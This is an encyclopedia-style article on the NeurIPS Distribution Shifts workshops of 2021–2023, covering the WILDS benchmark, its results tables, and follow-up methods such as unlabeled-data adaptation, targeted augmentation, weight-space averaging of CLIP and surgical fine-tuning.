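# The NeurIPS Workshops on Distribution Shifts (DistShift), 2021–2023

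## Distribution shift and the WILDS benchmark, to 2021

DistShift was a series of three one-day workshops at NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference, in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The first, *Connecting Methods and Applications*, took place online on 13 December 2021. It aimed to bring together researchers who design methods and people who encounter distribution shifts in fields such as medicine, conservation and education. Much of the background to the series comes from WILDS, a collection of test datasets that a team led from Stanford University had presented a year earlier.

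### The basic terms

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. A tumor classifier might be trained on tissue slides from three hospitals and then used at a fourth, where technicians stain the tissue differently. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes average error on the training data, which does not guarantee low error on different data.

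Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, put two common sorts of shift into one formula. They assume that data come from a set of domains, where a domain is a group of data from one source, such as one hospital, one camera or one country. Each domain $d$ has a fixed distribution $P_d$ over inputs and correct answers. Training data and test data are then two mixtures of domains with different weights:

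$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The weight $q_d$ is the share of the data that comes from domain $d$. In domain generalization, no domain has a positive weight in both the training and test mixtures. For example, a model may be trained on data from some hospitals and tested on data from others. The usual goal is a low average error on the new domains. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training but the proportions change, and the usual goal is a low error on the domain where the model performs worst. In one WILDS task, a model classifies land use from satellite photos, and the training set has far fewer photos of Africa than of the Americas. A standard model scored 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, so its worst-group accuracy is 32.8%.

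The two kinds of shift can occur together. In the satellite task, the training photos date from before 2013 and the test photos from 2016 or later. Accuracy differed between regions only when the test photos were taken later than the training photos.

The formula has limits because it holds each $P_d$ fixed. For example, a hospital may change its definition of a diagnosis, so that the same patient record should now get a different label. One can treat the hospital after the change as a new domain, but the old data may not indicate the correct labels for it. Koh and colleagues also leave out feedback loops, such as when a recommendation system changes the behavior it is supposed to predict.

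### Building WILDS

Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa led the project as equal first authors in Percy Liang's group at Stanford. Koh, Sagawa and Marklund (2020) presented it at NeurIPS on 6 December 2020. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) published a version with 23 authors at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Some of them came from organizations outside Stanford that work with such data, including the French agricultural institute INRAE and the drug-discovery company Recursion. The organizers in NeurIPS's 2022 listing for the *Workshop on Distribution Shifts* include Koh, Sagawa and a third WILDS author, Chelsea Finn.

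The benchmark has ten datasets, most of them substantially reworked from existing ones. The smallest has 6,515 photos of wheat fields and the largest about 540,000 product reviews. Koh and colleagues chose datasets by three criteria:

- The shift must cause a large loss. A standard model has to do much worse out of distribution (OOD), meaning under the shift, than in distribution (ID), meaning without it.
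- The task, the measure of success and the split between training and test data must match a real use. Training a pedestrian detector on daytime photos only and testing it at night would fail here, since any serious training set for pedestrians includes both.
- There must be some leverage, so that a better method could in principle succeed. Each training set therefore covers several domains and says which example came from which.

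Whether a dataset meets the first criterion can depend on what its OOD performance is compared with. A common practice is to hold back some of the training data, test the model on it, and call the result ID performance. But the ID and OOD scores then come from different test data, and one set may be harder than the other.

A model can score worse on new data partly because the new data are harder, as the wheat task in WILDS shows. The model must draw a box around every wheat head in an overhead photo. The training photos come from Europe and the test photos from North America and Australia. A standard model scored 77.1% on European photos held out of training and 51.2% on the test photos, a drop of 25.9 points. But growers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and crowded heads are hard to tell apart even for a model trained on such fields. Koh and colleagues therefore moved half of the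 test photos into the training set, removed an equal number of European ones, and tested on the remaining half. This model scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the Europe-only model on the same photos, a gap of 13.7 points. By this estimate, harder fields caused nearly half of the original drop.

The controlled comparison can also give a larger gap than the usual one. On RxRx1, a dataset of microscope images in which the shift is between batches of laboratory experiments, the gap was 9.9 points in the controlled comparison and 6.0 in the usual one. Koh and colleagues preferred the controlled comparison wherever they had enough data from the test domains to run it. It can still understate the gap, because a model that has to fit both old and new domains may do slightly worse on the new ones than a model trained only on those.

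### What the 2021 results were

The table gives the scores Koh and colleagues reported for standard training and for three methods designed to handle distribution shifts. Most figures are percentages, but the measures differ from row to row, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset and task | Shift | ID, ERM | OOD, ERM | OOD, CORAL | OOD, IRM | OOD, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
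| iWildCam: animal species | new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17: tumor tissue | new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1: genetic treatment of cells | new laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: molecular properties | new molecular structures | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat: wheat heads | new countries | 63.3 | 49.6 | – | – | 47.9 (ERM on the same photos: 51.2) |
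| CivilComments: toxic comments | worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW: land use | later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap: wealth (correlation) | new countries, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon: star rating | new reviewers, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150: code completion | new code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

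With standard training, models of the time performed worse under distribution shift on all ten WILDS datasets. According to the NeurIPS (2023) workshop announcement, fine-tuned foundation models led on several of the datasets by 2023, but substantial gaps remained.

The fall in accuracy from 93.2% to 70.3% on Camelyon17 is between different hospitals, so, as with the wheat fields, the test images may simply be harder to classify. To check this, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The shift itself therefore evidently lowers accuracy by a substantial amount. But the researchers had picked the test hospital because its slides looked most unlike the others. At a different unseen hospital, which they used for choosing among models, the same training gave 84.9%. Results at the test hospital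 also depended heavily on the random starting point of training, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten runs. Losses of 8 points at one hospital and 23 at another are too far apart to support a single figure for how much accuracy falls at a new hospital.

The CivilComments result has a different weakness, because the 92.2% is an average over all comments while the 56.0% is for the worst of sixteen groups. Each group contains either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one of eight identities, such as male, Muslim or Black. A controlled comparison was not possible because some groups are too small to train on alone. Comments that mention Black identity, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data. Part of the 36.2-point gap may therefore reflect comments on which human raters also disagree.

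### Three methods that mostly failed to help

All three methods use the domain labels that ERM ignores. CORAL (correlation alignment) adds a penalty when a network's internal features have different means and covariances in different domains. IRM (invariant risk minimization) adds a penalty when the best linear classifier on top of those features differs from domain to domain. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the error on the worst domain instead of the average error.

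ERM did better in 24 of the table's 28 comparisons with these methods, though often by less than the variation between runs. CORAL did slightly better than ERM on the camera-trap photos, and all three methods did better than ERM on CivilComments.

Most of the improvement on CivilComments seems to have come from correcting a shortage of toxic examples. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, closing a little under two fifths of the 36.2-point gap. But Koh and colleagues reached 69.2% with a much simpler method, standard training in which the model saw toxic and non-toxic comments equally often. Group DRO's score was only 0.8 points higher, and it varied by 2.0 points from run to run. CORAL and IRM also did no better than rebalancing alone, and Koh and colleagues attributed both methods' gains to the rebalancing built into their implementations.

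On the molecules, the penalties appear to have kept the models from learning even the training data, where ERM scored 36.1, CORAL 20.0 and IRM 15.9. The methods assume a decent number of examples in each domain, but that dataset has tens of thousands of training domains, many with very few molecules. The tuning may also have favored ERM, because Koh and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate to suit it and reused them for the other three methods, tuning only the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties. CORAL was also designed for a different problem, in which the developer already has unlabeled data from the new domain (a later extension of WILDS supplied such data). The results therefore don't show that domain labels are useless, only that methods with good records on other problems gave little help on these. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz had found much the same in 2020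 on older domain-generalization datasets.

### The datasets that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues also published results for several real shifts that they examined and rejected. On BDD100K, a set of driving photos, the task was to identify which of nine kinds of object appear in a street scene. A model trained on day and night photos scored 87.1% on a similar mix and 89.7% on photos from outside daylight hours. Moving from New York photos to California photos lowered the score by one point. A model trained on Amazon reviews up to 2013 was at most 1.1 points worse on any later year than a model trained on those later years. For Yelp reviews, the largest such difference was 3.1 points.

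Two other candidates failed for reasons other than small losses. One used records of New York police stops to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. When the model was set to find 60% of the weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged were carrying one, compared with 36.2% of the White pedestrians. The figure for Black pedestrians was still 13.1% when the model was trained on them alone, so a shift could not be the cause of the disparity. The researchers suspected noisier data, possibly a product of biased policing. The other candidate involved predicting where proteins bind to DNA in different cell types. It showed performance gaps, but training was unstable, and for one of the two proteins a single model could not fit all the cell types even without a shift.

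As these rejections show, the table's gaps are large because Koh and colleagues looked for datasets with large gaps. That is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it means that ten losses in ten datasets don't show that a new city or a later year will usually hurt a model. Even the driving result may not apply to other tasks on the same photos, since earlier work had found that models do get worse at night when they have to draw boxes around objects rather than just notice them.

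This selection is less of a problem for the comparison of methods. Datasets on which ERM does badly leave other methods more room to improve on it, and those methods still mostly failed to do so.

### Synthetic shifts or real ones

In the years before WILDS, most work on distribution shift used shifts that researchers had created themselves. They added noise to photos, recolored handwritten digits, or trained a model on cartoons and tested it on photographs. In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether progress on such tests would lead to progress in real settings such as hospitals.

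Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, argued that robustness to synthetic shifts mostly does not carry over to natural ones. They tested existing classifiers for ImageNet, the standard large collection of labeled photos, on both pixel-level changes and photos that differed naturally from the originals. Some of the classifiers had been trained specifically for robustness. The comparison controlled for ordinary accuracy, because a more accurate classifier will also score higher on shifted photos even if the shift affects it just as much. With that control, robustness to synthetic shifts was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. The only intervention that helped on several natural shifts was training on more diverse data.

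Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, judged synthetic tests more favorably. They built four new datasets of real shifts, including changes in artistic style, blur, camera operation and geographic location. They found that gains on artificial benchmarks could carry over to these datasets, as could the benefit of artificially altering the training images. Models trained with their own alteration method outperformed models pretrained on a thousand times more labeled data. Koh and colleagues grant that synthetic tests also let a researcher tell what caused a failure, because they change one thing at a time, whereas a new hospital changes the patients, the scanner and the stain all at once.

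The two papers' findings are closer than their conclusions make them sound. Taori and colleagues wrote that robustness interventions were "often (but not always)" ineffective on natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues found that no method helped consistently, and that the methods that helped with texture and fine image detail did not help with changes of geography. A reasonable reading is that results on a synthetic shift predict results on a real one when both shifts alter the same feature of the data. Training on artificial blur prepares a model for blurry photos, but there is little reason to expect it to help with photos from another country. Many of the shifts in WILDS, such as those across countries, reviewers or code repositories, have no obvious synthetic counterpart.

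Camelyon17 is an exception. Earlier work had identified staining as the main difference between hospitals in this kind of data, and on a variant of the dataset, artificially varying the stain colors in the training images had closed the gap between ID and OOD accuracy. This technique, chosen by people who knew the laboratory process, succeeded where CORAL, IRM and Group DRO failed. Koh and colleagues therefore ran two leaderboards for Camelyon17, one that allows such techniques and one that excludes them, so that general-purpose methods would compete only with each other.

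## The 2021 and 2022 workshops: connecting methods and applications

The first DistShift workshop, held online in 2021, had 85 papers on its NeurIPS program. The second took place in New Orleans on 3 December 2022 and accepted 96 papers (NeurIPS, 2022). All the papers at both workshops were posters, and four in 2021 and six in 2022 also had ten-minute talks.

The 2021 and 2022 workshops limited submissions to four pages, plus references and supplementary material, which reviewers were free to ignore. Neither workshop had official proceedings, so authors could submit work that was already under review elsewhere or later send it to a conference or journal. Acceptance was therefore a weaker endorsement than at the main conference, and the short paper was often a summary of a longer one.

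### The call and the speakers

In the call for *Connecting Methods and Applications*, the organizers encouraged papers that describe a real shift and its effects, and said it was "not at all necessary to propose a solution that is algorithmically novel". They especially wanted applications that machine learning researchers seldom discuss, such as education and conservation. They also asked for ways of testing models that go beyond a fixed split into training and test data.

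The speakers' topics closely matched the call. In 2021 Suchi Saria, who runs a health care laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, spoke about eight years of work on dataset shifts in practice, theory and policy. Ernest Mwebaze of Sunbird AI, a non-profit, spoke about shifts in AI for social good. In 2022 the sociolinguist Alicia Wassink analyzed the errors of speech recognition systems, and Sara Beery described geographic shifts in mapping city trees.

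Two other speakers came from fields that study the same problem under another name. Elizabeth Tipton, a statistician who works on education research, and Erin Hartman, a political scientist, both develop methods for judging whether an experiment's results hold for people and places outside it. Tipton spoke about improving study design. Researchers using a benchmark such as WILDS can't do this, because the data already exist and only the training method can change.

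The papers leaned more toward methods. Only two of the ten papers presented as talks name a field of application in their titles, one on diabetic eye disease and one on workers' careers. But the 2021 posters included studies of tire design, manufacturing and airline customers during COVID-19.

Sixteen people organized the three editions, according to NeurIPS (2021), NeurIPS (2022) and the 2023 NeurIPS listing. A dagger marks people who co-wrote WILDS or its later extension.

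| Editions | Organizers |
|---|---|
| 2021, 2022, 2023 | Shiori Sagawa† (Stanford), Pang Wei Koh† (Stanford, later University of Washington and Google), Fanny Yang (ETH Zurich), Hongseok Namkoong (Columbia) |
| 2021 | Percy Liang† (Stanford), Sergey Levine† (UC Berkeley), Kate Saenko† (Boston University), Jiashi Feng (National University of Singapore), Sarah Bird (Microsoft) |
| 2022 | Chelsea Finn† (Stanford), Jonas Peters (Copenhagen) |
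| 2022, 2023 | Rebecca Roelofs (Google), Jacob Eisenstein (Google), Masashi Sugiyama (RIKEN and University of Tokyo), Yoonho Lee (Stanford) |
| 2023 | Tatsunori Hashimoto† (Stanford) |

Five of the nine organizers in 2021 were WILDS authors, compared with three of ten in 2022 and three of nine in 2023. Finn, Peters and Sugiyama were invited speakers in 2021 and later became organizers.

### Beyond a fixed test set

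Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, objected to the usual framing of the problem. Testing on data from a new hospital instead of the old ones changes which errors are counted, but the score is still an average that gives every error the same weight. Mistaking a cat for a dog then counts as much as mistaking a person for an animal, and a model with 99% accuracy can still make severe errors in the remaining 1% of cases.

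Drawing on software engineering, they recommend that developers write tests for particular corner cases, rank failures by severity, test the model together with the rest of the system, and publish the test results.

Worst-group accuracy partly answers this objection, because good results on a large group can't offset bad ones on a small group. But someone has to define the groups first, and all errors within a group still count the same. A list of corner cases covers only failures that the developers thought of, and it doesn't show how often a model will fail at a new hospital. Rostamzadeh and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unknown how many failures their approach would catch that a benchmark misses. They accept that testing under distribution shift is important, and the two approaches look compatible.

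A fixed test set also leaves out the effect a model can have on its own future training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied a simple case in *Data Feedback Loops*. A company trains a photo tagger on tagged photos from the internet. Some users then post new photos with the model's tags, and the company retrains the model on the enlarged collection. In each round, people label $m$ new examples and the current model labels $k$. The distribution of photos stays the same, and only the labels can drift.

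Whether a bias grows depends on what the model does when it is uncertain. If two thirds of the women in a set of hospital photos are nurses, one third are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them, the most accurate classifier labels them all as nurses. The next training set then contains too many nurses. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses preserves the proportion.

Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on the drift. Suppose that a training procedure produces models whose bias differs from that of their training data by at most $\delta$ on average, and that $\delta$ does not grow as the dataset does. Then the model's bias will never differ from that of the original human labels by more than

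$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

no matter how many rounds follow. If the model labels 80% of the new examples, the limit is $5\delta$. If it labels half of them, the limit is $2\delta$.

In a test with small images, half of them of dogs, the share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds with 80% model labels, while accuracy improved by 1.6 points because the training set had grown. A second test used photos of activities, such as cooking, in which about 70% of the labels were female. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds this share reached 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50%. Most of the rise above 70% came from ordinary training, before any feedback. The bound was uninformative in this test because, with $\delta$ at about 20 points, it allows the share to reach 100%.

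With GPT-2, a small language model, the outcome depended on how the researchers generated text. They used the number of quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive output. When they sampled at random from the more probable words, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, the count rose from 2.5 to 5.7 and exceeded the estimated bound. Overfitting the model so that its outputs resembled samples from the training data cut the final beam-search figure to 0.8. This supports the theory but is hardly a practical remedy, because the model became far worse at predicting unseen text, with perplexity rising from 32 to 599.

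### A baseline that was too low

The finding that specialized methods rarely beat ERM on WILDS depends on how well the researchers ran ERM. In *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021), Irie, Schlag and colleagues reran the official code on FMoW (satellite photos) and iWildCam (camera-trap photos). They used fewer examples per training step, tripled the learning rate and checked more often for the best version of the model, which raised ERM's worst-region accuracy on FMoW from the published 32.3% to 34.8%. Fish, a method designed for distribution shift, had scored 34.6%.

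The 2.5-point gain is not large compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.5 points over three runs). But accuracy over all regions also rose, from 53.0% to 55.6%, and varied much less. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tuned ERM again on the same data and got a worst-region accuracy of 33.7%, or 34.8% with random alterations to the training images. The original FMoW baseline therefore seems to have been somewhat low. The problem did not affect every dataset, since their plain ERM scored 30.6 on iWildCam, close to the original 31.0.

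Choosing among models is harder, because labels from the test domains cannot be used. Koh and colleagues therefore chose their models on a validation set from other unseen domains. They found this at least as good as validating on the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the reverse on older datasets. Irie and colleagues showed that such a validation set can still be misleading on iWildCam, because its cameras also differ from the test cameras. Two ways of selecting a model from the same training runs gave 66.6% and 64.1% accuracy on the validation cameras, but 68.6% and 69.0% on the test cameras. A two-point lead in validation is therefore weak evidence that a model will do better in other domains.

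They also found that half of the cameras had photographed fewer than five of the 182 species. A method such as CORAL might then remove real differences between the animals as well as differences between the cameras. Irie and colleagues suggested that the skew could be a problem for methods that use domain labels, but did not test this.

### Unlabeled data helped on two datasets

Better tuning raises the baseline but adds no information about new domains. Unlabeled data can provide that information and are often easy to obtain. Hospitals, for example, accumulate slides that no pathologist has annotated. Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. They left out code completion, where every example already contains its answer, and the RxRx1 cell images, for which unlabeled data are not usually available.

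Sagawa and colleagues tested seven existing methods of three kinds. Domain-invariant methods, such as CORAL, penalize differences between the features of labeled and unlabeled data. In self-training, a model labels the unlabeled data and then trains on its own labels. Self-supervised methods pretrain a model on the unlabeled data with an artificial task, such as filling in missing words. The table shows OOD scores, using the original benchmark's measures. ERM here includes altered training images for the first four datasets and balanced classes for CivilComments. The last column gives ERM's score when it was also trained on the true labels of the unlabeled data, where these were available.

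| Dataset | ERM | Best method with unlabeled data | ERM, extra data labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 | 91.4 (SwAV) | – |
| FMoW | 34.8 | 37.8 (Noisy Student) | 58.7 |
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 32.1 (Noisy Student) | 44.0 |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.45 (SwAV) | – |
| GlobalWheat | 50.5 | 49.3 (Noisy Student) | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 | 27.5 (Noisy Student) | – |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 66.9 (Pseudo-Label) | 69.4 |
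| Amazon | 54.2 | 53.9 (masked language modeling) | 56.4 |

Only Camelyon17 and FMoW show a clear gain. On Camelyon17, altering the training images had already raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, probably because the alterations included color changes that resemble differences in staining. Pretraining with SwAV, a self-supervised method, added another 9.4 points and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 to 2.0.

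Poor implementation probably does not explain the failures. On an older test of the shift from photos to sketches, the same implementations of all the methods tried except CORAL beat ERM. FixMatch, a self-training method, did very well on the sketches but scored 71.0% on Camelyon17, 11 points below ERM. FixMatch keeps revising the labels it gives the new data throughout training, whereas Noisy Student fully trains a model before using that model's labels. Sagawa and colleagues suspected that the constant revision does harm.

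The last column suggests two different problems. On FMoW and iWildCam, the additional photos contain useful information, since true labels raised the scores by 23.9 and 11.8 points, but the methods extracted little of it. On the two text datasets, even true labels added less than 3 points, so a better method for using the unlabeled texts would probably not have helped much.

### Features or the final layer

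In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) investigated which part of a neural network fails under a shift. Most of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer turns these into a prediction. Researchers had often assumed that ERM learns the wrong features, such as the background instead of the animal.

To test this, they fine-tuned an image network with ERM on the training domains, froze its features, and retrained only the final layer on data that included labeled examples from the test domain. They called this "cheating" because domain generalization forbids it, but it shows how well a final layer could do with those features. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points above the best existing results, and usually close to that of a network trained in full on all the domains. The same procedure did not reliably work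 on features from before fine-tuning, so the result was not simply due to the network having enough features for a linear layer to fit anything.

On these datasets, models trained with ERM had already learned most of the features needed for the new domain, but their final layer used them poorly. If a developer can get a few labeled examples from a new domain, retraining that layer may be enough.

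Without such labels, one has to find a better final layer from the training domains alone. Domain-adjusted regression (DARE) does this by putting the features of all domains on a common scale. For each domain $e$, let $\mu_e$ be the mean of the features $x$ and $\Sigma_e$ their covariance. DARE looks for one linear classifier $\beta$ for all domains:

$$\min_\beta \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\!\left[\ell\!\left(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\;y\right)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\right)=\tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\;\text{ for every } e$$

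Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $K$ is the number of classes. The factor $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$ removes differences in scale and correlation between domains. The constraint gives every class the same probability at each domain's mean, so the unknown mean of a new domain should have little effect on predictions. The method uses an average over the training domains for the new domain's covariance.

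DARE beat ERM by about 3 points on each of the four domains of one dataset, Office-Home, but was 3.6 points worse on one domain of another dataset. The gains were far smaller than those from using test-domain data to train the final layer. A good final layer existed, but the training domains did not contain enough information for DARE to find it.

Part of the gain may also come from simple rebalancing, as on CivilComments. On clip art from the DomainNet dataset, ERM scored 57.6% with frozen features and DARE 61.7%, but ERM weighted to adjust for domain size reached 61.0%. Most of the shifts in these experiments are from photos to drawings or between other styles. Since several methods for unlabeled data worked on sketches and failed on WILDS, the result may not carry over to new hospitals or countries.

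### Using knowledge of the application

Someone who knows an application can often tell which differences between domains are irrelevant. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues used this idea in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), after first presenting it at the 2022 workshop. Their augmentations, which are artificial changes to the training data, randomize the irrelevant differences and preserve the useful ones. In camera-trap photos, for example, the exact position of a tree is irrelevant, but a savanna background makes some species much more likely than others. Methods that remove every difference between cameras lose this information too.

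They analyzed the idea in a linear model with $D$ training domains and $p$ features that vary by domain, assuming unlimited data from each domain. Let $C$ be the extra error from ignoring all $p$ features, compared with the best possible model.

- Augmentations that randomize all $p$ features give an extra error of exactly $C$, however many domains there are.
- Standard training gives at least $C(1-D/p)$ when $D$ is smaller than $p$. With 100 cameras and 500 such features, the extra error is at least $0.8C$. More photos from the same cameras would not lower this limit, because irrelevant details still happen to coincide with useful ones in so few places.
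- Targeted augmentation gives an extra error that shrinks roughly as $(\log D)/D$, once there are enough domains to learn the useful features.

For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut out the animals and pasted them onto backgrounds from other cameras that had photographed the same species. This raised the OOD score from 30.2 to 36.5, while the best competing method reached 33.3. Pasting onto backgrounds from any camera gave 34.7, so most of the improvement did not depend on preserving the habitat. Habitat mattered more on a new dataset of bird calls from different microphones. The score rose from 27.8 to 37.8 when they mixed calls only with recordings from the same region, but only to 33.7 when they used recordings from all regions.

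Varying the stain colors on Camelyon17 gave an accuracy of 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method in the same experiments. SwAV had done slightly better, at 91.4%, but with about 600,000 unlabeled images from the test hospital. The stain augmentation used knowledge of the staining process instead and needed none of those images. The drawback is that someone has to design a new augmentation for each application, and the one for camera traps also needs outlines of the animals.

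Large pretrained models soon reduced the advantage of such designs. In 2021 Sagawa and colleagues had judged that existing pretraining on broad data was not enough for WILDS, since many of their models already used it. Gao and colleagues later fine-tuned CLIP, a much larger model pretrained on images and text from the internet. Without targeted augmentation, it scored 96.0% on Camelyon17 and 43.5 on iWildCam, well above the smaller networks trained with targeted augmentation. Adding the augmentations to CLIP's fine-tuning still raised its scores by 1.1 and 2.0 points, respectively.

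## The 2023 workshop and the turn to foundation models

The third DistShift workshop took place in New Orleans on 15 December 2023 under the title *New Frontiers with Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large models that developers pretrain on broad data, usually from the internet, and then adapt to many tasks. The 2021 NeurIPS program had already listed several posters on pretrained models. By 2023, researchers needed to explain why fine-tuned foundation models led on several WILDS datasets and why they still had a gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores.

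### The call and the program

In the call for papers, the organizers sorted the open problems into four groups. Under "empirical trends" they asked what makes foundation models robust, such as the diversity of the pretraining data or the size of the model, and whether larger models do worse on some shifts. Under "pretraining" they asked how much it matters that web data look so different from the data of a specialized task, such as reading medical notes. A model fine-tuned for that task faces one shift from the web to the hospitals that supplied the fine-tuning data, and another from those hospitals to a new one.

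The third group, "adaptation", concerned the known problem that fine-tuning can remove some of the robustness a model gained in pretraining. The last group, "generation", went beyond most earlier work, which had studied models that predict a label or a number. The organizers asked how a generative model responds to a kind of prompt that was rare in its training data, and whether generated data could make classifiers more robust.

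Papers that didn't involve foundation models were still welcome, according to the call Sugiyama circulated in *NeurIPS 2023 Workshop on Distribution Shifts* (2023). NeurIPS lists 57 papers for the day, fewer than at either earlier workshop. Four of the six papers chosen for ten-minute talks were about foundation models. One of the others was about predicting medical risk when outcome data are missing, and the other was about detecting out-of-distribution inputs. One invited speaker was Ludwig Schmidt, whose group had helped create OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and the web dataset LAION-5B.

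### What fine-tuning costs

In pretraining, CLIP learns to match images with their captions. This lets it classify photos without further training, which researchers call zero-shot use. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the model picks the caption that fits the image best. Zero-shot accuracy is often lower than a specialized model's, but it drops unusually little when the style of the images changes.

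In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, a poster at the first workshop, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) measured how much of this advantage survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five other image sets showing ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original data collection, ImageNet-R contains paintings and sculptures, and ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes. ImageNet-A contains photos that an older network had misclassified. The table gives accuracy in percent.

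| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned, last layer only | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Fine-tuned, all layers | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

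Fine-tuning all layers raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points but lowered average accuracy under distribution shift by 4.8 points. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles the fine-tuning data, and fell most on ImageNet-A, by 12.3 points.

The remedy is very simple. If $\theta_0$ are the weights of the original model and $\theta_1$ the weights after fine-tuning, one uses a model with the weights

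$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this model beat the fine-tuned model by 8.3 points and the zero-shot model by 3.5 points under distribution shift. It was also slightly better than the fine-tuned model on ImageNet itself, and it takes no more compute to run because it is a single network.

Averaging the weights of two models trained from separate random starting points usually gives a model that does no better than chance. But the fine-tuned model starts from the zero-shot model, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. The two models also make different mistakes. When only the last layer changes, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs, so the more confident model tends to determine the prediction. The fine-tuned model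 was more confident on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model was more confident on the shifted images.

Averaging also makes it easier to choose a model without labels from the new domain. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies under shift as much as 8 points apart, a difference that a developer looking only at ImageNet could not have seen. The choice of $\alpha$ matters much less. Choosing it in hindsight to maximize average accuracy under shift gave 77.4%, only half a point more than $\alpha = 0.5$.

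On WILDS, averaging improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points for the satellite photos of FMoW and 6.2 points for the camera-trap photos of iWildCam. The original CLIP scored below 30% on both, so the gains did not come simply from reverting to good zero-shot predictions. The method needs a pretrained model that can attempt the task before fine-tuning, and Wortsman and colleagues tested it only on image classification.

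### Which layers to change

A developer with a few labeled examples from the new domain can fine-tune on them. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a poster at the second workshop, compared updating the whole network with updating one part and freezing the rest. The usual advice was to update the last layers, because the early ones detect general patterns such as edges and textures.

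In the experiments, the best part of the network to update depended on what had changed. For blurred or noisy images, it was the first block of layers. When the classes stayed the same but their contents changed, for example to different kinds of vegetables, it was a middle block. When the relationship between features and labels changed, it was the last layer. On small corrupted photos, updating only the first block beat updating the whole network by almost 3 points.

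They also tested two WILDS datasets, using CLIP models that they had first trained on the original domains. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy for each choice of layers to update, with standard deviations over three runs in parentheses.

| Dataset | No update | Input (embedding) layer | First three layers | Last three layers | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 86.2 | 95.6 (0.4) | 92.5 (0.5) | 87.5 (4.1) | 90.1 (1.5) | 92.3 (1.7) |
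| FMoW (new years and regions) | 35.5 | 36.0 (0.1) | 39.8 (1.0) | 44.9 (2.6) | 36.9 (5.5) | 38.9 (0.5) |

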